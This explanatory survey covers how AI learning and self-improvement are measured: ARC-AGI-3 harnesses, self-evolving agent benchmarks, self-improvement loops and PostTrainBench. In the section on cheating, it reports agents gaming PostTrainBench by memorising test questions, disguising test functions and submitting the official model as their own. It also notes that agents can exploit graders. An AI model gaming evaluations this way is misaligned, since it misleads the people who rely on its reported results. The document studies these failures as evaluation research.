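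ARC Prize interprets the harnesses as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models through one minimal interface, where each model must decide what to write down. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and thinks a future AGI should be able to manage under those conditions. The Provider Adapter tests how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. OpenAI considers its own settings the better test because it trains its models with them and uses them in its products.

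OpenAI has the better argument about what was holding its models back. An agent can't learn much from experience if the software deletes its reasoning about that experience. ARC Prize's objection to handcrafted harnesses doesn't apply to retained reasoning and compaction, since neither contains anything about the games. But the Standard harness is the safer choice for comparing companies, because a gain on a provider's own software may come from the software. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

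Critics also disagree about whether the adapter is a special advantage. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as proprietary and out of reach for rival developers, while The Next Web says that any developer can use the features through OpenAI's public interface. Both can be right, because customers can use the features, but only with OpenAI's models. Other companies' models can also improve this way. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

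### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. Before launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even on the games they solved. Instead, the leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as a person. If so, the score depends mainly on whether a model understands a level, and the action count adds less information than the designers hoped. ARC Prize concludes instead that a score for completion alone would have missed how quickly Astra learned.

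How quickly a model learns during the test is little guide to how much it practised beforehand. The human testers had no preparation for these games, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra trained on. Opus 5's prior practice is also unknown. Anthropic hasn't explained the model's jump, though The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. The private games guard against memorised solutions, and their unfamiliar mechanics make general practice less useful, but they don't show how much practice a model has had. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures only part of what Chollet defined, because it counts experience during the test but not before it.

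Efficiency can also be measured in money as well as moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game for 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's launch post that Astra was a meaningful step change in how efficiently models learn. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra an AGI, partly because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

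### Gain, retention and transfer

ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent's first time playing a game, but an agent can also keep notes to use the next time. Agno, a company that makes software for agents, had GPT-5.6 Sol play the public games repeatedly, with written manuals to consult from the second run on. Over four runs, the number of actions fell from 9,422 to 7,189, while the scores were 96%, 100%, 95% and 100%. These figures are Agno's own, and they show only that notes help an agent repeat the same games, which is the easiest use of notes.

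Researchers call an agent self-evolving if it turns its experience into lasting memories or written skills, usually without changing the underlying model. Testing such an agent takes more than one number. In the example below, which uses invented scores, two agents practise a skill in rounds 1 and 2 and then do unrelated work in rounds 3 to 5. The evaluator tests the skill on held-out tasks, some similar to the practice tasks and some with a changed layout.

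| Agent and test | Round 0 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P, similar tasks | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Agent P, changed layout | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| Agent Q, similar tasks | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| Agent Q, changed layout | 30 | 42 | 42 |

Gain is the rise on similar tasks from round 0 to round 2, which is 30 points for P and 15 for Q. Transfer is the rise on the changed layout over the same rounds, which is 2 points for P and 12 for Q. Retention is how much of the skill remains after the unrelated work. P loses 20 points between rounds 2 and 5, and Q loses none. An evaluator would choose P based on gain alone but Q based on transfer or retention. A single test in round 5 would show Q 5 points ahead on similar tasks, but not that P had led by 15 points in round 2.

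Part of an agent's gain may not come from learning. If a copy of agent P with no notes scored 45 in round 2, perhaps by chance, only 25 points of P's 30-point gain would count as learning. An agent that selects its own test tasks could also seem to improve by selecting easier ones, so *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) requires evaluation tasks to be outside the agent's control.

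### Skills that don't carry over

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) presents EvoPathBench, which takes such measurements on simulated trading. Its market data combine public records from the Binance exchange with generated data that follow similar patterns. In one of its six task families, prices drift steadily in one direction. In another, temporary price deviations tend to fade, so a different strategy works better. The benchmark has 1,800 streams of tasks, each with five learning episodes. After each episode, the evaluators freeze the agent's notes and test a read-only copy on held-out episodes.

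The order of the episodes depends on what the stream is meant to test. For generalization, the agent practises one family five times and then faces both similar tasks and tasks with a changed presentation or different opponents. For retention, it practises one family twice and then gets three episodes from other families. For rule adaptation, it learns a relation over three episodes, and the relation then changes for the last two.

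Every result is a comparison with a baseline agent that follows the same stream and keeps no notes:

gain = score of the learning agent − score of the baseline

retention loss = average of max(0, score after episode 2 − score after episode 5), minus the same average for the baseline

rule adaptation = change in score since episode 3, minus the same change for the baseline

The evaluators also repeat the test with the notes switched off. If the score doesn't drop, the notes were not the reason for the gain. Four of the nine methods show how differently the measures can turn out, in the benchmark's own score units:

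| Method | Gain on similar tasks | Gain on changed tasks | Retention loss | Adaptation after one episode | Adaptation after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 | −0.21 | +0.67 | +0.28 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.82 | +0.29 | −0.48 | −0.64 | +0.23 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 | +0.53 | −0.58 | +0.41 |
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.46 | −0.17 | −0.31 | +0.47 | +0.72 |

Seven of the nine methods beat the baseline on similar tasks, but four of them fell below it when the tasks changed. SkillBoost had the largest gain on both kinds of task. Switching off its notes lowered its score on the held-out tasks by 1.24 points, so much of its gain there came from its written skills. SkillOpt gained 0.76 points on similar tasks, but its notes had almost no effect on its held-out scores.

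A negative retention score means that the agent lost less than the baseline, which had learned nothing. The baseline can still show a loss because scores vary from run to run and the formula counts only drops. Single-Evidence Memory scores well on retention, but it had no gain to forget because its notes made it worse at the task. Averages hide large losses. SkillOpt lost 0.53 more than the baseline on average, but 5.2 more in the worst tenth of outcomes.

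Single-Evidence Memory adapted best to a changed rule after two episodes, even though it was the worst at learning from similar tasks. SkillBoost led after one episode but had lost more than half of its advantage after the second. Lin and colleagues conclude that no method adapts reliably. They attribute much of this to selection, because agents often produced updates that would have helped considerably on held-out tasks but didn't choose them. Five episodes of trading are a narrow basis for general conclusions about agents, but the comparison with a baseline and the test with notes switched off would work in any field.

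### Separating new learning from old knowledge

An agent that improves at trading may be discovering something new or recalling what its model read about markets. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to rule out recall in *Learn2Play Bench*, a set of 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules, which they invented so that no model could have read about them. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work doesn't. They prefer text to the grids of ARC-AGI-3 because ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how well a model perceives the grids. ARC Prize disputes that perception is what limits the leading models, because they can solve some of the same games from the same grids when given a good harness.

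Agents play each game five times, except for the five hardest games, which they play ten times each. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same, so the agent has to apply what it learned to a new situation. Learning gain is the average score of the last few attempts minus that of the first few. If an agent scores 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, averaging two attempts at each end gives a gain of 55 − 25 = 30. Li and colleagues also fit a line to the scores from all the attempts and report its slope, which is 10 points per attempt in this example.

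With the same coding harness, OpenCode, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, but Qwen 3.8 Max, which averaged 51.1, gained more (25.2 points against 23.0). A model that starts well has less room to improve, so its gain may understate how well it learns. Small differences in gain may also be noise. Li and colleagues tested a version of Opus 5 that kept nothing between attempts. It couldn't learn from one attempt to the next, so its gain should have been about zero, but it was −5.1. That error is more than twice the 2.2-point difference between Qwen and Opus 5.5.

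The clearest result is that an agent's improvement can depend on what it keeps from earlier attempts. With the model Kimi K3, adding the full record of earlier attempts to the prompt gave an average score of 48.0 and a gain of 16.9. EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt, had the same average but gained only 1.8. Rewritten instructions can preserve mistakes. In a game about making gems, one EvoTest agent reacted to a failed combination by writing a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. An agent with the full record could have gone back to the evidence. But with Opus 5, EvoTest had a higher average than the full record, 51.3 against 48.2, though its gain was slightly smaller.

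OpenCode did better than all of these methods with the same models. Opus 5 gained 21.3 points with OpenCode and at most 12.3 with any other method. OpenCode lets the model decide when to reread earlier feedback or run a calculation, while the other methods follow fixed steps. As with ARC-AGI-3, the harness affects how much a model appears to learn.

The best human player had a higher peak score than Opus 5.5 (84.3 against 80.1) but a lower average (53.5 against 61.0). Li and colleagues chose the top players by their peak scores and then compared those same scores with the agents', which favours the humans. The top five people together had a peak of 75.1, lower than that of Opus 5.5. Differences in behaviour are more informative than the scores. People tried more varied strategies and repeated themselves less, while agents often settled for a strategy that partly worked. Agents also sometimes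 learned a rule but failed to plan with it. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests but left a later guest with nowhere to go.

### Equal success with fewer tokens

An agent that already succeeds nearly every time has little room to raise its score, but it can still learn to do the same work with fewer tokens. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma et al., 2026) therefore tracks token use as well as success rate. It arranges 32 tasks into streams of related tasks, unrelated tasks, and tasks in which the agent has to infer what the user wants. It counts tokens instead of steps because an agent can reason more at each step without taking more steps, and it doesn't use running time because that depends on the hardware.

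Jiang and colleagues tested agent frameworks with success rates between 85% and 96.7%. On one task, however, the framework OpenClaw used 31.2 times as many tokens as GenericAgent. When the agents repeated a task, GenericAgent's token use fell by about 68%. OpenClaw's barely fell, and it rose when unrelated tasks came between the repetitions. They call the steady fall "genuine evolution" and its absence "pseudo-evolution".

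The evidence of learning here is the fall in cost over repetitions. The factor of 31.2 is only a difference in cost, and an agent that never learned anything could have a low cost from the start. Even a 68% fall on a repeated task may mean only that the agent saved a script and reran it. That is useful, but the same reduction on related tasks would be better evidence of a skill. An agent with no room left to reduce its cost would also appear not to learn by this standard.

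### Learning over hours of feedback

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures learning within a single long task. It has 134 tasks in areas such as scientific research, software engineering, formal mathematics and games, and agents can work on each for at least 12 hours. *EdgeBench* argues that ordinary benchmarks are unsuitable for measuring learning because agents usually solve short tasks from memory and can't learn from a test that gives no informative feedback. It also excludes tasks that depend mainly on vision, because agents might fail them through poor vision rather than poor learning.

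Feedback comes at two speeds. The agent can run its own tests as often as it likes, and it can submit work to a separate judge that checks it against hidden cases and returns a score or comments. The evaluators also score the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the results. They ran five models three times on each task and fitted this curve to the average of the best scores so far:

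S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time when the curve reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steeply it rises. With a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of two hours and β equal to 1, the score is 30 after two hours, about 51 after twelve and about 55 after twenty-four, so the second twelve hours add only about 4 points.

The curve fitted the average scores closely, with an R² of at least 0.997 for every model (1 would be a perfect fit). Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within about a point. But on single tasks, scores stalled for hours, jumped or fell back. Some of the smoothness in the averages is expected, because a best-so-far score can't go down and averaging over 134 tasks evens out the jumps. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398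 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390, so the data support an S-shape in general more than this particular formula.

A rising score doesn't prove learning either. An agent with a fixed 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, even if it forgets everything in between. The paper's comparison with restarts is stronger evidence of learning, because agents that carried their experience forward did better than agents that kept starting again. Repetition alone can't explain that result, but knowledge the agents already had might, as Li and colleagues worry. A programmer who already knows everything needed for a large project still takes hours to write it, and the score rises during that time even if the programmer learns nothing.

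ByteDance Seed also reports that the learning speed of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since September 2025. The paper dates from July 2026, so the trend covers about three doublings.

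## Whether a system can improve itself or train a better model

A self-improving system makes lasting changes to its own code, harness or weights so that it performs better later, whereas an agent that learns by keeping notes usually leaves its model and most of its code unchanged. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an ideal version, the Gödel Machine, which could rewrite any part of itself but only after proving that the change would raise its expected future reward. Nobody knows how to write such proofs for a language model, so today's systems test changes instead. Their progress depends on the quality of the test, because a misleading score can lead a system to keep a change that doesn't help.

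### The loop and its objective

In each round of a self-improvement loop, the system proposes a change to itself, an evaluator scores the changed version, and a rule determines whether to keep it. The next round starts from one of the surviving versions.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe the system at round t as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θₜ is the model's weights and Σₜ is the harness. In slightly simplified notation, one round of improvement is

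Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ; E(Aₜ))

E(Aₜ) is what the system produces by running on tasks, such as records of its failures or proposed edits. U is the rule that turns this material into a lasting change, and it takes all earlier versions as input so the system can go back to one of them. Changes to the harness are quick and easy to undo, while changes to the weights take more compute, and it is hard to tell which of them caused a later failure.

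This definition covers a lot of ordinary training. Jiang narrows it by requiring the agent to do at least one of three jobs itself: choosing the goals, judging the results or writing the updates. A loop in which people have fixed all three can serve as a control. If the control achieves the same gain on the same budget, the agent's contribution made no difference.

Ren and colleagues also give the evaluation a formal objective. For each round t from 1 to T, the evaluator measures

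mₜ = average of Φ(x, τ), with bₜ ≤ B_max

Here x is a held-out task, τ is the record of the system's attempt at it, and Φ is the score for that attempt. The resources used so far are bₜ, and B_max is the budget. The result is the whole series m₁ to m_T. Suppose two systems start at 50 and have the same budget. One reaches 62 after two rounds and falls to 57, while the other climbs steadily to 59. The first system ranks higher by best score and the second by final score. The first system could go back to its 62-point version, but only if it can tell that this version was better.

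Ren and colleagues want evaluators to report costs, human help and failures on previously solved tasks alongside scores. Reporting human help is important because people may be doing much of the improving. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, relied on its user to interpret the output and remove bad rules. Ren and colleagues also recommend that one component propose changes and another decide whether to accept them, since a component that does both can confirm its own mistakes.

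### A better system and a better improver

A system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving systems. Suppose version A scores 40 and uses a fixed budget to turn itself into version B, which scores 50. To test whether B is also better at improving systems, an evaluator has to give A and B the same starting system and the same budget. If both raise a 40-point system to 50, B is no better than A at improving systems. If A raises it to 50 and B raises it to 55, B is better. Measuring how much B improves itself would be a less fair comparison, because B starts at 50 and its remaining faults may be harder to fix.

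The best-known self-improvement loop is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is a coding agent that edits its own harness while the underlying language model stays fixed. The program keeps an archive of earlier versions and picks one to modify, favouring those with high accuracy and few descendants, so accuracy helps steer the search. The chosen version edits its own code in response to tasks it has failed, and the new version then takes a coding test. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

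The rise in scores showed that the machine had become a better programmer. Zhang and colleagues assumed that this would also make it better at modifying itself, since modifying its harness is a programming task. The full machine scored higher than a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, which supports the assumption. However, repairing a known bug and deciding what to change in an agent are different skills. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests the second skill directly by measuring how well a language model can improve an agent's harness.

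*Beneath the Surface* (2026), an analysis of how agent harnesses evolve, finds that the strongest existing agent is not necessarily the one that can be improved the most. This is a reason to keep an archive of agents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, instead of always modifying the one with the highest score.

### How selection turns noise into progress

Suppose a loop produces 80 variants of a system, none better than the original. Each has a 50% chance of solving any item, and the evaluator tests each on 200 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Most variants score between 46% and 54%, but the loop keeps the one with the highest score.

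Let F(z) be the probability that a variant scores less than z standard errors above 50%. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 80 do so is F(z) multiplied by itself 80 times. Setting that to one half gives the median of the highest score:

F(z)⁸⁰ = 0.5, so F(z) ≈ 0.991 and z ≈ 2.4

The best variant appears about 8.4 points better than it is. The average error is slightly larger, at 8.6 points, because the highest score is occasionally very high. The loop's measured accuracy would be 58% or 59% even if the system had not improved.

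Chance alone would also make a chart of the best score so far look like a learning curve that is starting to flatten. On average, that score would be 5.4 points too high after 10 variants, 6.6 after 20, 7.6 after 40 and 8.6 after 80.

The error is smaller when the variants' scores rise and fall together. Evaluators usually give every variant the same items, so an unusually easy set raises all the scores without favouring any one variant. If the correlation between scores is 0.5, the average error falls to about 6 points. Real differences between variants also reduce the error. If the variants' true abilities vary as much as the noise does, the winner appears about 12 points better than the average variant, and about half of that advantage is real.

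Using 800 items instead of 200 would halve the standard error but quadruple the testing needed for every variant. Testing only the winner on fresh held-out items takes less work. Those items played no part in choosing it, so a system with a true accuracy of 50% should score about 50% on them. Small gains are still hard to detect, because if the original and the winner are each tested on 200 fresh items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 5 points. The held-out test also loses its value if developers consult it after every round and report the best result, because they are then selecting on its noise too.

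The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its agents on at most 200 tasks, so selection could have inflated its 50% score by several points, but it can't explain a rise of 30 points. Later evaluations separate selection from testing. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) bounds the selection error and also scores the evolved systems on held-out tasks. Bespoke Labs' AutoResearchExam, a benchmark of 29 machine-learning research tasks, lets agents see a validation score for 24 hours but measures how quickly they improve a hidden test score.

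Some gains carry over to held-out tasks. *Raven* (2026) reports experiments in which a method called HarnessBank chose a harness on training tasks and then ran it on tasks withheld from the search. The weights of the model, Qwen3.6-27B, stayed fixed. Scores rose on all seven benchmarks, including by 15.4 points on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, and by 13.7 points on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The withheld tasks came from the same benchmarks as the training tasks, so the results show that the changes help with similar work but are weaker evidence about unfamiliar work.

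### Gains on some tasks, losses on others

A higher score can also hide lost abilities. If an agent solves 100 of 200 tasks before a change and 110 after it, it may have gained 10 tasks and lost none, or gained 40 and lost 30. A user who relied on one of those 30 tasks is worse off. *Beneath the Surface* identifies this as a gap between benchmark gains and practical usefulness. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that fixing failures doesn't guarantee that the agent will still succeed where it did before. They propose a validation rule that a changed harness must pass before the system adopts it.

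Counting the tasks an agent can no longer solve after a change requires running each one several times, because results vary between runs. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks would, on average, pass 50 tasks in one run and fail the same 50 in the next, even if it had not changed. A rule that rejected every change after which a solved task failed would then reject nearly every change. *Beneath the Surface* finds that stricter rules for accepting new versions can discard useful alternatives. A self-improvement loop therefore has to balance the risk of losing an ability against the risk of rejecting a version that would have led to something better.

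### Improvement without a target score

In the loops above, people chose the test that guided the improvement. *Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent only a broad goal, like telling a person to become a better physicist. The agent has to decide what the goal means, find or create training data, choose how to update itself, and work out whether it has improved. It can change its weights or its harness. The evaluators then test the result on 520 hidden items that experts wrote for six such goals.

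The agents could carry out the mechanical steps of training and harness editing, but changing the weights rarely produced gains, and those gains were unstable. The best evolved harness did worse than Qwen-Agent, a human-engineered harness. Wu and colleagues attribute many of the failures to measurement. Agents often trained on data that didn't match the goal and relied on their own narrow tests, so gains on those tests didn't carry over to the hidden items. Further searching and training sometimes erased earlier improvements.

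Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) obtained more positive results in *RSI-Env*. They started with the model Qwen3.8-27B and a minimal harness that could run commands and summarise its own history. The system had ten rounds of up to three hours each to change its harness, its weights or both. A separate controller kept the evaluation data out of the system's reach. If a new version was valid and executable, the controller used it for the next round, whatever its benchmark score.

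In one run the system could choose what to improve. In three others it had a broad goal of reasoning, tool use or knowledge. None of these runs gave it the name of a benchmark or any benchmark feedback. These are the scores, in percent, before and after:

| Goal of the run | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | SimpleQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
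| Initial system | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| Open choice | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Tool use | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |

Each run with a broad goal raised at least one score related to that goal, but every run also lowered at least one other score. The knowledge run gained 6 points on factual questions and lost 12.2 on science questions. Its average score across the four tests changed by 0.1 points. The instructions required the system to preserve its other abilities, so these losses mean it failed part of the assignment.

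Some of the gains are too small to mean much. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so the rise from 12.4% to 14.6% is a difference of two tasks. AIME has 30 questions with three attempts each, so the 3.3-point gain in the open run is three more correct answers out of 90. The 8-point gain on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, is better evidence. Each row also describes a single run, so it is unclear how often another run with the same goal would do as well.

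Benchmark feedback had mixed effects. When Qu and colleagues named the target benchmark and let the system check its score, it reached 18.0% on Terminal-Bench and 60.0% on AIME. But the run that targeted SimpleQA ended at 65.6%, 16.4 points below the initial system. Removing the grader had a clearer effect in PhysRSI-eval, where late successes fell from 15 of 36 to 5 of 36. A grader helps an agent recognise which of its changes work, but the agent can also exploit it, and these counts don't separate the two effects.

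Qu and colleagues also had stronger models improve the same Qwen system. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's Codex harness, did not consistently improve the system more than it improved itself. With the knowledge goal, Sol raised SimpleQA to 86.6% and Astra left it at 82.0%, while Qwen reached 88.0%. This seems to support the distinction between being a better system and being better at improving one. But Sol stopped after little more than an hour in these runs and Astra after four to seven, while Qwen worked for 25 to 29 of its 30 hours. The stronger models also never submitted a retrained version of Qwen that the controller accepted. They may have misjudged when to stop rather than been poor at improving the system, and a test with equal working time would help show which explanation is right.

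### Agents that train other models

An agent can also contribute to AI progress by training a different model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tests whether agents can carry out post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a useful assistant. The agent gets a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor, but no starter code or training data. It may use any method except training on the benchmark's test data, altering the evaluation software or substituting another model.

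The benchmark pairs each of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with each of seven targets, so one full evaluation takes 28 runs. The targets include mathematics, programming, science questions, health advice and function calling, which is turning a request into a correctly formatted instruction for a piece of software. Rank and colleagues ran the evaluation three times for most of the leading agents and once for the others.

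In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train the base version of Gemma 3 4B to write short Python functions. A first check on 20 problems gave a score of 0%. The agent assembled about 203,000 training examples and filtered out some that resembled the test problems. After nearly six hours, training ran out of time at 38% complete. The agent then reduced the data to 20,000 examples and repaired a missing configuration file, and the trained model scored 28.7%. A last attempt with 30,000 examples reached 37.3%. The whole run took nine hours and 20 minutes, and using Opus cost $4.62. Because the agent measured its progress on the target benchmark, it could favor versions that scored well by chance, which could slightly inflate results of this kind.

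The overall score is a weighted average. For each target i, the weight is proportional to

1 / (score of the official models − score of the base models)

The official models are instruction-tuned versions of the base models, released by the same developers. They score 29.2% on AIME 2025 and the base models score 1.7%, a gap of 27.5 points. The gap on function calling is 83.5 points, so AIME counts about three times as much as function calling.

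When the paper appeared in March 2026, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% without training, and the official models scored 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, so agents had improved quickly. Scores also depended on the harness, as GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% with OpenCode.

Much of this gain didn't require training. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, their average rose from 7.5% to 18.1%. Base models can often produce the right answer but format it wrongly, and the examples fix some of that. Most of the remaining difference comes from function calling, where examples hardly helped. The base models scored 1.7% on it with examples, while the models that Opus 4.6 trained scored 75.9%. Without function calling, the published scores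 average about 18.9% for the models that Opus 4.6 trained and 19.4% for the base models with examples.

Function calling is also where agents beat the official models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official release. The comparison favours the agents because they could spend all ten hours on one skill, while the companies were building general assistants. But the companies used far more computation, so the results show that an agent can do useful specialised training with much less.

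Rank and colleagues count a third win, on science questions, where an agent raised Gemma 3 4B to 33% and the official model scored 31%. This is much weaker evidence because the test has 448 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 2 points, and the 33% is the best result from dozens of runs. Picking the best of that many runs could easily produce a 2-point lead.

### Cheating and its effect on the scores

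Rank and colleagues use a language model as a judge to inspect each run for cheating. If the judge finds test data in the training set or finds that the agent substituted another model, the run gets the untrained base model's score. This resembles METR's usual rule for time horizons. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can err in both directions, and any cheating it misses still raises the agent's score.

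The audit of the newer agents found 23 violations. Opus 4.6, the best agent, committed 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions from the test but kept their logic and instructions. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions and repeated them ten times so that its model would memorise them. Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model and submitted the official one instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no violations.

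Some cases are less clear. The function-calling data appears online with a section labelled "train" that contains the test items, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used it. This contaminates the result whether or not the agent understood what it was doing. The 89% on function calling came from the same agent on the same target, so it should be treated with some caution, although the judge should have reduced the score of any run in which it found a violation. Opus 4.6 studied the questions its model got wrong and created training examples to address those errors. If the errors come from the final test, the test is no longer held out, even though a human developer might call this ordinary error analysis.

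### Known recipes and new methods

The agents in PostTrainBench rarely tried unusual methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, and they always applied it after supervised fine-tuning, which is the established order. The agents spent most of their effort preparing data and adjusting settings.

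Whether this counts as AI research is debatable. Choosing data, fixing broken training runs and adjusting settings take up much of a researcher's time, and automating that work could speed up a laboratory even if the agent produced no original ideas. Rank and colleagues therefore treat their results as early signs of research automation, at least for narrow targets with a clear score. But they expect agents to reach about 30% with familiar techniques that are easy to find online. Matching the official models would probably require harder methods, such as training on the outputs of a stronger model, and might require new ones.

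Accuracy can't settle this dispute because a standard recipe and a new one can reach the same score. A useful baseline would be a fixed training script that follows common practice and is given the same ten hours. An agent that only matched the script would show that it can carry out known work. A consistent lead would show that the agent's decisions added something, and people could then inspect those decisions for new ideas.

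Other benchmarks test different parts of the work. AI4AI-Bench (Chi et al., 2026) focuses on designing training algorithms. RSIBench-Data fixes the training process and lets the agent choose only the data. PreTrainBench, from late 2026, covers pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. In the NanoGPT speedrun, agents try to train a small language model faster, and their results can be compared with human records. These tests can show where an agent's gain came from, although an agent can recall a published algorithm as easily as a published data recipe.

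### From one round to many

Recursive self-improvement requires the improved system to make the next improvement. PostTrainBench doesn't test this because its agents are leading models, while the models they train have at most 4 billion parameters and don't take over the training. RSI-Forge runs three sessions in a row and passes code and notes from each to the next, but the model's weights and the harness stay the same. Later sessions can therefore build on earlier work without the model or harness getting better.

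A single round also gives no information about the size of later gains. Let the first round gain g points, and suppose that every later gain is r times the previous one. After n rounds the total is

g × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds g points and each later round adds r times the previous gain. With g = 10 and r = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never reaches 20. If r = 1, each round adds another 10 points. If r = 1.2, ten rounds add about 260 points on a scale without an upper limit. The first round gives the same result in all three cases because it depends only on g.

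The knowledge run in RSI-Env is one of the few published cases with two successive gains. The initial system changed its harness, and its SimpleQA score rose from 82% to 85%. The changed system then trained new weights on 48 examples it had written, and the score rose to 88%. Two equal gains would put r at 1, but each gain is only about 15 of the 500 questions, with a standard error of roughly 2 points, so r could be close to zero or well above 1. The two rounds also changed different parts of the system.

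Qu and colleagues describe this as sustained recursive improvement, and the improved version did carry out the second round. But the first improvement may not have made the second one possible, because the original system might have written equally good training examples if asked to update the improved version. Running both improvers from the same starting point, several times each, would show whether the first round had produced a better improver.

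Gains can also run out because the loop changes only part of the system. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* tested this on Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters by combining the original and evolved harnesses with the original and trained weights. With the original harness, training alone raised the held-out score by 0.13 at both sizes, which matched or exceeded the gain from evolving the harness. The gains from training and from evolving the harness partly overlapped. For the smaller model, training added only 0.08 on held-out tasks when the evolved harness was already in place. For the larger model, training alone did as well as the evolved harness, so one could replace the other.

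The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a loop can keep raising a score over many rounds by making better use of a fixed language model. RSI-Env also allows the weights to change, but so far it has documented only two successive gains on one test, along with a large loss on another. The evidence for one useful round of improvement is therefore much stronger than the evidence that each round makes the next one easier.

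## Progress per dollar and per GPU-hour compared with human experts

An agent can improve an AI system and still be a poor use of money if people would have made more progress on the same budget. To compare the two, evaluators plot score against resources spent for both the agent and human experts, then read off what each needed to reach a given level of progress. Results in dollars or GPU-hours are easier to interpret than a difference in scores, because halving the GPU time for a result means the same thing on every problem, while a 10-point lead may be trivial on one benchmark and very hard to get on another.

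In 2024, RE-Bench produced early curves of this kind, using machine-learning research problems that METR also uses for its time horizons. Agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR finds the same pattern in PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents reproduce published AI research. Neither benchmark measured agents by the budget at which people overtook them.

### The expenditure horizon

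In July 2026 METR proposed using that crossing point as a measure, the expenditure horizon. If A(x) is the improvement from spending x dollars on the agent, and H(x) is the improvement from spending the same amount on people, the horizon is the budget x, above zero, at which

A(x) = H(x)

Suppose a 1% speedup costs $2,500 of human labour, METR's estimate for the problem it studied. An agent achieves a 1.2% speedup with its first $1,000 and then makes no further progress. People would gain 0.4% with $1,000 and match the agent's 1.2% with $3,000, so the agent's horizon is $3,000. With $5,000, people would reach 2%, while the agent would still be at 1.2%.

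The agent's own costs barely affect the horizon. An agent that found the same 1.2% for $100 would also have a horizon of $3,000, though it would be the better buy. METR therefore describes a second measure, the cost saving, which is what people would have charged for the same progress minus what the agent cost, measured at the point where it makes sense to switch to people. The saving is $2,000 for the agent in the example and $2,900 for the cheaper one. METR prefers the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate.

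Running an agent twice wouldn't double its gain, even if it beats people on a budget of $1,000. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples quickly and finds little left on a second run. On this view, an agent will look worse than it is on a problem that other agents have already worked on, while earlier human work doesn't affect the comparison.

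An agent that stays ahead of people at every budget has no horizon, so METR suggests describing it by its cost per 1% of improvement instead.

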